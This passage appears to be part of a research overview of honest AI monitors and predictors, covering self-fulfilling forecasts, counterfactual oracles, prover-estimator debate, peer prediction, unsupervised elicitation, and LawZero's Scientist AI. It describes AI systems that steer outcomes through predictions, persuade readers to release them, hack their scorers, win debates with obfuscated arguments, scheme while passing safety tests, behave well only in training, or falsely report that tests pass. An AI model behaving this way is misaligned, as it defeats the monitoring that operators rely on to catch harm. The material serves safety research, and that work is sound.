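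The incentive can also favor a forecast that makes a disaster more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the prediction and then decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. We calculated that the AI gets its best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. The chance of a run is then 94.6%, and the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%.

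### How large the error can be

For yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where p is the best-scoring report and L is the most that the true probability can move for each unit of change in the report. In the security example, L is 0.5 and p is 0.575, so the bound is 0.0375, exactly the error in the first row of the table. If L is only 0.1, the error can't exceed 5 percentage points. That may be tolerable for a report near 50%, but it could hide most of a 5% risk.

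In their simulations of yes-or-no questions, the worst errors reached the bound whenever L was 0.5 or less. In their 948 random examples with five possible outcomes, the errors were usually well below the bound. They averaged 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives an exact formula for forecasts that pull the outcome toward themselves. If q is the original probability and α (below one half) is the strength of the pull, the best report under the Brier score is

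q + α(2q − 1) ÷ (2 − 4α),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With α = 0.2, an event with a 20% chance gets a report of 10%, and its actual chance becomes 18%. Chan also adds an expected fine that grows with the square of the misstatement. A larger fine reduces the error, but no finite fine removes it except when q is 0, 0.5 or 1.

### Scores and training methods that reduce the error

A developer can make the error on yes-or-no questions as small as they like by choosing a different strictly proper score. Oesterheld and colleagues use scores whose penalty for the same misstatement grows exponentially with the probability. If the growth rate is K, the error is at most L/K.

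The drawback is that accuracy matters far more at some probabilities than at others. If L is 0.5 and the developer wants errors of at most one percentage point, K has to be 50. The same small misstatement is then penalized about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. Training would concentrate on the heavily penalized range and could leave the monitor inaccurate elsewhere. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a tight guarantee has a similar imbalance. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

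When several reports would be accurate, these scores also don't make the monitor indifferent between them. An exponential score favors either the highest or the lowest, depending on the direction in which its penalties grow. A developer would at least want them to grow in the direction that favors the less harmful outcome.

Another approach treats past outcomes as fixed when updating the monitor, so training never rewards it for changing them. Suppose the developer repeatedly retrains the monitor this way on similar security flaws, and its reports go from 0.90 to 0.45, 0.675 and 0.5625, eventually settling at 0.60. If staff responded so strongly that each extra point of reported risk removed more than one point of actual risk, the reports would swing back and forth instead of settling. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that methods like this could be safer because they don't choose among accurate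 reports to serve a goal. Joint scoring also aims to remove the reward for steering.

Even when these methods work, they produce the 0.60 report, which leaves a higher chance of harm than a report of 0.90. The staff need to know what will happen if they do nothing, but 0.60 already includes the effect of their response.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that rewards the 0.90 report. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume the worst about it, namely that it is extremely intelligent and that some answer would persuade its readers to release it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

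1. People ask about a quantity F that they will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random event, which has a small probability, decides whether to erase the answer.
4. If the answer is erased, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle with a proper score.
5. If the answer is not erased, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

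Let E be the event that the answer is erased, and let m be the expected value of F given E. With squared error as the penalty, the oracle's expected reward is

Pr(E) × expected value of −(F − o)² given E + Pr(not E) × 0

= −Pr(E) × [(o − m)² + variance of F given E].

When E occurs, nobody has read the answer, so o can't affect either m or the variance. The probability of erasure doesn't depend on o either. The only part the oracle can change is (o − m)², which is smallest at

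o = m.

The best answer is therefore the expected outcome if nobody reads it. If F is 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, m is the probability of harm without the warning. An answer that would persuade readers to release the oracle earns nothing extra, because the reward is always 0 when they can read it.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram of causes and effects. The oracle's answer can still influence the real world, but no path leads from the real world back to its reward, and this removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

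The derivation also shows why the oracle must not be able to influence the random draw. Under this score, an erased answer earns at most 0 and usually less, while an answer that people read always earns 0. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore prefer that people read all its answers.

### The 26-company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the predictions, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read a prediction, that company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted profit. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer, and it learned only from erased predictions.

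Its error on erased predictions fell to zero. Its error on predictions that people read did not, because it was forecasting what would have happened if nobody had read them. A company that would have earned 6 shows the difference:

| Prediction | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|
| 6 (counterfactual) | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 |
| 10.5 (self-confirming) | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 |

The experiment confirms that a simple learner can find the counterfactual answer from erased cases alone. It doesn't test resistance to manipulation, because the network could only output a number and could not plan how to influence its readers.

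An investor might find the prediction of 6 unhelpful because it assumes that nobody reads it, which is false once the investor does. Heitzig criticizes counterfactual answers for this reason and proposes reporting a range that remains correct however people narrow it down. For this company, one version of the method gives a range from 6, the profit without a prediction, to 10.5, the self-confirming profit.

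### What erasure means for a monitor

Heitzig's objection is weaker for warnings, because the operator usually wants to know how likely harm is if nobody heeds the warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, similarly argues that when people ask an oracle to identify future risks, they want predictions that will fail because people act on them. In the security example, Heitzig's method would give a range from 0.45 to 0.90 if staff responded to its midpoint. The counterfactual oracle would report the upper end, 0.90.

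The meaning of the report depends on what the system does after an erasure. If the system blocks every action that has no report, an action whose report was erased can't cause harm, so the monitor's best report is always 0. The action therefore has to go ahead as if the monitor had raised no concern. Other safeguards keep working, so the report gives the risk that remains with them in place.

That requirement makes erasure dangerous. In the running example, the monitor assigns a 0.75 probability of harm to 80 actions a day. If the operator erased 2% of these warnings to get labels, 48 of the actions would run in a month and about 36 of them would be harmful. The operator could accept this for actions that waste a little computing time, but not for actions that might leak customers' data.

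Erasing a low report does no extra damage because the action would have run anyway, so the operator can score these cases without erasing anything. The scores for erased warnings would then need the usual inverse weight, here 50. This saves labels, but the operator still has to erase some warnings, which remains dangerous.

When reviewers can judge the harm of a blocked command from its text, their verdicts can replace the outcome, as long as the reviewers haven't seen the report. Harm is harder to judge this way when the danger develops over time, as with a security flaw that attackers may or may not find. Hospitals can randomly assign whole wards to use a prediction model or not, but Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials can be expensive, slow or unethical. They also describe models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. These can learn from ordinary records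 only with strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

### Imagining the erasure instead

Holtman proposes a version that never hides a real warning, because erasure happens only inside the AI system's model of how the world works. The system first learns this model, then uses it to predict what would happen if its screen stayed blank, and shows people the prediction.

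The system may have no data on how people respond to a blank screen. Holtman suggests learning from times when people received answers to unrelated questions, since those answers gave them no information about the current question. A monitor could learn from similar faults that no one had warned about. This method would be unreliable if those faults went unnoticed because they were harder to detect. If people did fix a fault, they also couldn't directly check the prediction for it.

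*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a compromise in which people commit to ignoring the model's output if a truly random number takes a certain value, then ask the model what will happen in that case. The imagined situation can then actually occur, without being common. The commitment still has to be credible, because if the model predicts that people will look at its output anyway, it would predict a different outcome.

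Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, avoids erasure by limiting the oracle to a short list of answers thought to be safe. A monitor that reports a whole-number percentage is close to this design. It has only 101 possible messages, so it has little room to persuade anyone to release it. But people always read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can still change the outcome.

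### Asking again, and asking someone else

An operator who loses a warning will naturally want to ask again, which changes the question that the first monitor is answering. Suppose that after erasing a report on the security flaw, the operator asks a second monitor, whose report has a 98% chance of being read. If the second monitor reports 0.90, the chance of harm falls to 0.45 when staff read it. The first monitor's best report is then

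0.98 × 0.45 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.46.

When the first report isn't erased, staff read 0.46 instead of 0.90 and the chance of harm is 0.67 instead of 0.45. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that people must not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that people would follow this rule, because they would want an answer to every question and could rephrase one whose answer was erased. Answers to related questions could also reveal the erased answer.

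Several oracles running at the same time can bring back self-confirming reports. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its own forecast but people do read the other's. The only stable forecasts under these conditions are fixed points.

In the security example, erasing reports independently can completely undo the design. Suppose two monitors report on the flaw, the operator erases each report independently, and staff respond to the average of the reports they can read. If the first report is erased, staff still respond to the second, so the first monitor's best report is about 0.9 − 0.5 × (the second monitor's report). The same formula applies to the second monitor, so both settle on about 0.60, the same answer that ordinary retraining produces.

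A single random draw that erases both reports would bring the answer back to 0.90. This is possible when one operator controls all the monitors, but it removes every warning at once. If competing companies run the oracles, they would have to coordinate their draws. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the same problem for imagined erasure, since a model may expect other models to predict its output and people to read those predictions.

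### Outcomes that no automatic check can score

Armstrong and O'Rourke limit the oracle to questions precise enough for an automatic system to score. They warn that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the system scores the unread ones. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased unread.

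A monitor can meet this condition for a service outage or a failed test. The condition is much harder to meet for a hidden backdoor or a subtle error in research. If the automatic check finds only a tenth of backdoors, the monitor gets its best score by reporting a tenth of the true risk. Its reports would look perfectly calibrated against those labels, and waiting longer would help only if the backdoors eventually caused visible damage.

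The scoring doesn't have to be fully automatic, though. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that people can study the question and produce the label themselves, as long as the oracle's answer can't influence them. A team could investigate an erased case for weeks and open the stored report only after agreeing on a verdict. This would improve the labels for many faults, but not for those a careful investigation would miss.

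### Learning on randomly chosen cases

Wei Dai mainly argues that the counterfactual oracle is less exotic than it sounds. In machine learning terms, it combines supervised learning from independently produced labels, continued training during use, and random selection of training cases. Erasing an answer just means choosing that case for training. A reader of *True answers from AI*, an earlier post about the idea, similarly summarized it as hiding a learner's output whenever its developers gather training data.

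On this reading, the design is closely related to Christiano's counterfactual oversight, which also labels a random share of cases after the system has reported. The oracle also requires that nobody act on the report before the label exists. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2019), the oracle's designer agrees that an ordinary sequence predictor can replace the reward-seeking agent, so the elaborate rewards are optional.

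This makes the proposal easier to build, and the guarantee for random audits still applies. But after conditions change, the system may perform badly until it has trained on enough erased cases to adjust. Wei Dai also worries that a system might predict that someone hostile will take control of its training labels, and start giving answers that serve that person.

### Whether training produces a system that ignores its influence

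The derivation shows which answer earns the most reward, but training might produce a system that pursues something else. Alex Turner objects in the comments on Wei Dai's post that the scoring system is a physical machine, which the oracle might find a way to affect. Making the machine hard to hack would not stop the oracle from looking for ways around the developers' precautions.

Wei Dai first replied that storing the answer in memory and comparing it with an independent label should be much safer than letting people read the answer. Paul Christiano added that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, wouldn't favor hacking the scorer. Wei Dai then raised the harder problem of distinguishing a system that tries to predict the label from one that tries to make the label match its prediction. If neither gets a chance to interfere during training, they give the same answers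 and get the same scores, so developers would need to examine how the systems work internally to tell them apart.

A system might also sacrifice accuracy now to get easier questions later. Evan Hubinger considers this plausible even if training never rewards it, because caring about the future may be a simpler goal than caring about only one question. Wei Dai argued that gradient descent should remove such behavior because it worsens the current score. Christiano said that most common training methods are known to optimize performance roughly within one episode, which here means one question. That is a good reason not to expect such behavior by default, but a system could still behave well in training and differently when an opportunity appears.

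Rubi and Johannes are more pessimistic about the strongest form of safety, in which a system ignores any effect its predictions have. They think this is unlikely to arise by default and know of no way to make it more likely. But they also give a reason why training might produce honest reports. A system that maximizes its score has to estimate the probabilities and then work out which report would score best, while an honest one can stop after estimating the probabilities. Training may favor the simpler method when both earn the same score. Other researchers hope to avoid the problem by training a predictor without any feedback from the consequences of its reports.

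Erased cases can catch a system that often distorts its reports to influence readers, because those distortions lower its score whenever the report is erased. Like random audits, they are much less useful against a system that waits for a rare opportunity, because people will probably read many false reports before one is erased.

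## Questions no reviewer can settle: prover-estimator debate and peer prediction

Random audits and erased reports both rely on someone eventually producing a correct label. When even a careful reviewer can't do this, the monitor learns to predict the reviewer's verdict instead of the truth. To get honest answers when nobody can check the whole answer, researchers have tried having models argue until a person can settle what remains, scoring models' reports against one another, and extracting what a model already believes.

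### Obfuscated arguments

In an AI debate, two models dispute an answer and narrow the dispute step by step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One model writes the code, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, and the second disputes a step that calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

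This fails if a dishonest model can split an easy question into hard ones. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both models that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. The dishonest model claims the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to challenge one at random. If the debate goes through five levels, with three subclaims at each, the opponent would find the flaw in 1 debate out of 243.

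Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it arose in debates between people. The dishonest model doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so giving the honest model the same abilities doesn't help.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities. In July 2026, they revised the protocol to correct an error in the main theorem. It now works as follows:

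1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator states the probability that it is. The prover earns a small reward in proportion to the probability that the estimator gave its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into a few subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
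4. A program works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier number in the direction the prover named, the prover wins the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover wins or loses the gap between this verdict and the estimator's probability.

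The estimator loses whatever the prover wins.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that a program is safe. It splits the program into three parts and says that each is free of flaws. One part is flawed, but neither model can tell which. The estimator believes that exactly one part is flawed, so it gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each part a 2/3 chance of being free of flaws. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison.

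The prover then picks a part and says that 2/3 is too low. The reviewer finds the part clean two times out of three, and the prover wins 1/3. Otherwise it loses 2/3. Its expected gain is

(2/3 × 1/3) − (1/3 × 2/3) = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns zero on average. The prover would have done better to admit at the start that the program was unsafe, because the estimator would have agreed and the prover would have earned the full first reward.

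### Why an honest argument must be stable

Now suppose the program is safe and the prover says so, but the estimator lies. The prover offers three true pieces of evidence. The stakes are 4/9 for the first answer, 2/3 for the comparison and 1 for the reviewer's verdict. The prover's expected reward depends on how much of the evidence the conclusion needs:

| Evidence needed | Estimator's probability for the claim | Probability for each piece | Prover's expected reward |
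|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three | 1 (honest) | 1 | 0.44 |
| Any two of three | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| All three | 1 (honest) | 1 | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

When any two of the three pieces are enough to support the conclusion, the estimator has to understate each piece by 0.40 to make its false estimate of 0.40 for the conclusion look consistent. The reviewer's verdict then exposes a large error, and the estimator loses by lying. When the conclusion needs all three pieces, the estimator only has to understate each by 0.20, and it gains by lying.

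Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In the example, ρ is 1.5 when any two pieces are enough and 3 when all three are needed. If 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, because the majority is lost if a quarter of the favorable studies are overturned.

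The stakes have to grow by a factor of ρ each round. Raising ρ enough for the argument that needs all three pieces would make lying unprofitable again, but it would cut the prover's guaranteed reward for honesty from 4/9 to 1/9. With d levels of subclaims, this reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), so the training signal is weak when arguments are long and fragile.

### Probabilities that the opponent cannot fault

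In the example of the unsafe program, the estimator gave each part a 2/3 chance of being clean, although two parts were certainly clean and one certainly wasn't. The protocol accepts these numbers because the prover can't do better. More precisely, let f be any test that the prover has enough computation to run on a claim, an answer and the estimator's probabilities. The estimator meets the standard if, for every such f,

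|average of f on true answers − average of f on answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities| < δ,

where δ is a small number.

Calibration is a weaker requirement of the same kind. It tests only whether claims turn out to be true as often as their stated probabilities imply. A monitor that always reports the overall rate of harm passes that test, but it would fail the stronger one if the prover could recognize some cases as more dangerous than others. The stronger standard therefore requires the estimator's probabilities to be as informative as the prover's knowledge allows, but no more. It also holds only on average over many questions, so the estimator may still be badly wrong about a particular one.

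The main theorem shows that an estimator can meet this standard with somewhat more computation than the prover uses. The bound on this computation grows as q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, because the estimator has to consider every combination of answers. Going from 3 subclaims to 10 multiplies the bound by about 7 million, so q has to stay small. In return, useful training signals appear after roughly ρ^d debates, where d is the number of levels. With ten subclaims per round, five levels and ρ equal to 2, that is about 32 debates, compared with 100,000 if an opponent challenges subclaims at random.

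The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train one. It constructs the estimator by starting with equal probabilities and repeatedly correcting any error that the prover could detect. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so developers have to hope that ordinary training finds a good estimator.

### What the guarantee assumes

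An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it raises and give a stable argument. If it can't, the protocol becomes less useful but doesn't start rewarding false answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) says that the protocol returns no answer in that case.

These conditions must hold almost always for the trained prover to be right on nearly all questions. With a ρ of 2 and five levels, the theorem guarantees correct answers on 95% of questions only if each condition fails on at most 1 question in 6,400. Developers could at least notice a failure, because the prover's average reward would fall below a known level.

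Other assumptions do affect safety. The estimator must know what the prover knows. In the comments on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving explains that the two should be the same model or very similar ones, since a stronger prover could win with arguments that the estimator can't assess. The person who judges the last claim must also be right. When a commenter asked what would happen if people always rated unpleasant claims as improbable, Irving agreed that systematic bias could make the result unsafe.

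Developers can make an argument stable by collecting many pieces of evidence and going with the majority. This works only if the pieces are independent, and the protocol doesn't check whether they are.

Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it shouldn't much change people's views on whether obfuscation is a problem. An operator could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is to accept honest arguments that are long and fragile, such as a proof in which every step must be correct, while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same. Prover-estimator debate rejects both. Irving agreed with her assessment. Mathematical proofs may not need debate, since computer proof checkers can verify them. But many software security claims also need every part to hold, and most have no formal proof.

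Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran the first full training test. Two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters debated reading-comprehension questions, and a stronger model judged the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the Brier score. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimates were all close to 0.5.

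Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through gradient-based training. But the prover's behavior hardly changed during training, so the estimator never faced an opponent that had learned to exploit it. The study also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The results are better evidence that small models struggle to split up claims and estimate probabilities than that the incentives fail.

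### Peer prediction

Debate still needs a person to judge the last claim. Peer prediction works without a verdict, because it scores a model's answer by how well that answer helps predict other models' answers. Joint scoring also compares two models, but it requires a known outcome.

In their slides on the method, Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn on its way back to where it started? Most people say 3, but the answer is 4. Someone who knows this can often guess that another person will say 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 expects others to say 3 as well. An observer who can't solve the puzzle can therefore identify the better solver by checking which of the two correctly predicted the other's answer.

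Turning this directly into a reward would be a mistake, because a model could score well by answering at random. Suppose each model earns points for predicting the other's answer and for being hard to predict. A model that answers the question randomly but honestly predicts the other's answer gets full credit for its prediction, and the other model can rarely predict its random answer.

The repair is to ask each model only for its answer. A third model, called the expert, reads one model's answer and uses it to predict the other's. If A is the answer being scored and B the other model's answer, the score is

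ln Pr(B | A) − ln Pr(B),

where both probabilities come from the expert. If A raises the expert's probability for B from 20% to 60%, the score is ln 3, or 1.10. If A misleads the expert and the probability falls to 10%, the score is −0.69. A random answer gives the expert no useful information, so it can't be expected to earn more than zero. The expert can in turn be rewarded for accurate predictions with a logarithmic score.

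*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proves that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no model can gain by being the only one to lie, and no other stable set of strategies gives a higher reward than honesty. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared beliefs when there are many varied models and experts. Neither theorem rules out collusion.

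### How well peer prediction worked

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields and hid the correct answers from the scoring system. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters, then recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

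A small expert also did well at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the model was more than a hundred times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on what it reads because it can't work out the answer itself, so honest and misleading answers change its predictions more.

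A different test is less encouraging. It measured how closely scores tracked whether individual answers were correct, for models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
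| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. The best result came from the largest ordinary judge. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are usually low, but that doesn't explain why the sign changed. An operator who has a capable, trusted judge should probably use it, and keep peer prediction for models that no available judge can assess.

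Choosing the expert is also difficult. When Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest one scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on which expert was paired with which model. One of the best pairings had an expert larger than the models it assessed, so a size gap doesn't fully explain success. They recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers, but again, the results may not carry over to questions without known answers.

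Peer prediction worked best in fields such as mathematics, physics and biology. Across topics in the humanities, average scores were almost unrelated to accuracy, and in general knowledge, higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. Peer prediction can also reward a dishonest majority. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. The method was more resistant to this with a smaller expert.

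The most serious problem for monitoring is knowledge that only one model has. If one monitor notices a hidden backdoor and its finding doesn't help the expert predict what the others will report, the monitor gains nothing by reporting it. Qiu and colleagues hope that in a large, varied group no model could be sure that it alone knows something, but they call this remedy a heuristic. The scores also only rank answers, so an operator would need another method to turn them into probabilities of harm.

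### Finding a model's beliefs without reliable labels

A model may already represent the right answer even if nobody can label it. Unsupervised elicitation tries to find this answer without labels. One method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each statement twice, once marked true and once marked false, and looks for a direction in the model's activations along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Easy-to-hard generalization instead trains on simple questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and applies the result to hard ones.

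Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests made these methods look too good. They built tests around three problems that are likely to arise in real use. Anthropic published their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, in March 2026.

The first is that truth may not be the most prominent feature of a statement. Many properties divide statements in two, including whether a liberal would agree with them, and a method that only looks for consistency may find one of those instead. Canavan and colleagues added a note to school mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by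 less than 5. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

The second problem arises when harmful examples are rare. The researchers asked models to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. Only easy-to-hard generalization exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, partly because it never used the unbalanced data. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. These results are the closest to a monitor's work, where most actions are harmless.

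The third problem is questions that the model can't answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics problems with claims about political values, which a good method should score near the middle. Some methods ranked the mathematics answers well, with an AUROC above 0.80, but all gave about as much confidence to political answers as to mathematical ones. One prompting method came to label all liberal answers as correct.

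The researchers also tested two possible remedies. The first combined many unsupervised predictors, in the hope that at least some tracked the truth. The second combined unsupervised elicitation with easy-to-hard training, so that the easy questions could rule out irrelevant features. Combining predictors fixed the political bias on politicians' statements, but not a similar problem with online comments. No technique did well on all three challenges.

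The study used Llama models from 2024, which judged each statement without reasoning first, and it didn't test fine-tuning. Newer models might do better. But the scoring was generous in that the researchers used labels to choose which end of the scale meant "true", picking whichever gave the better AUROC. An unsupervised method doesn't determine this, so an operator without labels would have to guess, and might not notice a failure until it caused serious harm.

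### Confidence in an overall safety assessment

Developers may soon face all these difficulties at once if AI agents take over AI safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system isn't scheming. The researchers argue that this estimate could be far too confident even if none of the research agents are scheming.

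One reason is that the individual studies may contain errors that reviewers miss. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be the ones people find hardest to see. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Even if every study is sound, the estimate can be wrong because the studies may share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the prior probability of scheming is 50%, and a safe system passes each test 80% of the time while a scheming one passes 40% of the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes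 as often as a safe one. Ten passes then reduce the probability only to 9.2%, and a hundred would reduce it only to 9.1%.

Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share more assumptions than human researchers do, and they can produce more papers than anyone can compare. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing forms of debate don't handle this well because they rely on the answers to subclaims being easy to recombine. The estimator in prover-estimator debate assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims, so it could represent a weakness shared by ten papers. But it would have to weigh 1,024 combinations, and the prover and estimator might both overlook the same assumption.

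Developers also can't check such an assessment the way they check a monitor that reports on thousands of actions a day, because each new system gets only one assessment, and a serious error might become apparent only after deployment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on groups of related events with known outcomes, and on finished research projects too recent to be in the agents' training data. These tests could reveal whether agents routinely treat related evidence as independent, though developers would still have to judge whether good results carry over to questions about scheming.

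## The Scientist AI: a predictor meant to have no stake in the outcome

Most of the designs so far take a capable model and reward it for honest reports. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded in 2025 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead wants to train a predictor that never has a reason to prefer one outcome to another. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the formal argument for this design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026, revised July 2026). They call the system the Scientist AI and its central model the Predictor.

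The main worry behind the Scientist AI proposal is "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified. A model may pick it up from imitating text by people who have goals, or from being rewarded during training for how its answers affect the people who rate them. The proposal changes the training data to address the imitation problem and changes the training signal to address the reward problem.

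### Recording who said what

Before training, a process called contextualization turns every source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the output of executed programs, and proven statements become factual records. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, a flat-Earth claim becomes "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" followed by the claim, so the record is true even though the claim is false.

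The distinction matters for a monitor because agents describe their own work. If a coding agent writes "All tests pass", the Predictor takes as input the fact that the agent wrote those words, and has to estimate whether they are true.

The estimate it aims for is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating an initial estimate, called the prior, on the evidence. Suppose that 70% of the agent's patches pass their tests. The agent claims success for 98% of the patches that pass and 50% of those that fail. Out of 100 patches, it makes about 69 true claims and 15 false ones, so the posterior probability that a claimed success is real is

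68.6 ÷ (68.6 + 15) = 0.82.

The claim raises the probability from 70% to 82%, not to 100%.

The Predictor is meant to do this for everything in its data at once. Its prior covers possible causal models of the world, written as programs, and gives shorter ones more weight. Updating on the dataset D gives more weight to the models that explain it well. For a statement y in a context x, the target is

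P(y | x, D).

No computer can calculate the posterior exactly, so LawZero would train a neural network to approximate it. The training objective has to be zero when every answer equals the posterior and positive otherwise. An answer that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, because poor data can make the posterior wrong.

A second model, the Explainer, suggests statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. When the evidence contains a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that the Explainer can be allowed to produce misleading arguments, because a neutral Predictor evaluates them.

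### Whether "true" comes to mean true

This is meant to avoid training a model that only predicts what people would say. In the earlier guarded-diamond example, the data would record what people said about the diamond, but an operator would ask whether it is there. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the intended meaning because one fact can explain many records, including measurements and statements by different people in different languages.

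But if all the witnesses watched the same camera, "the picture shows a diamond" explains their statements as simply as "the diamond is there" does. Only evidence from another source, such as a scale under the diamond, can tell these explanations apart. Canavan and colleagues' experiments are a warning, since methods that looked for consistent answers often found political leaning instead of truth.

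Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The paper is more guarded and acknowledges that eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved, because the network may represent things that never appear in its statements. It also proposes tests, such as checking whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated.

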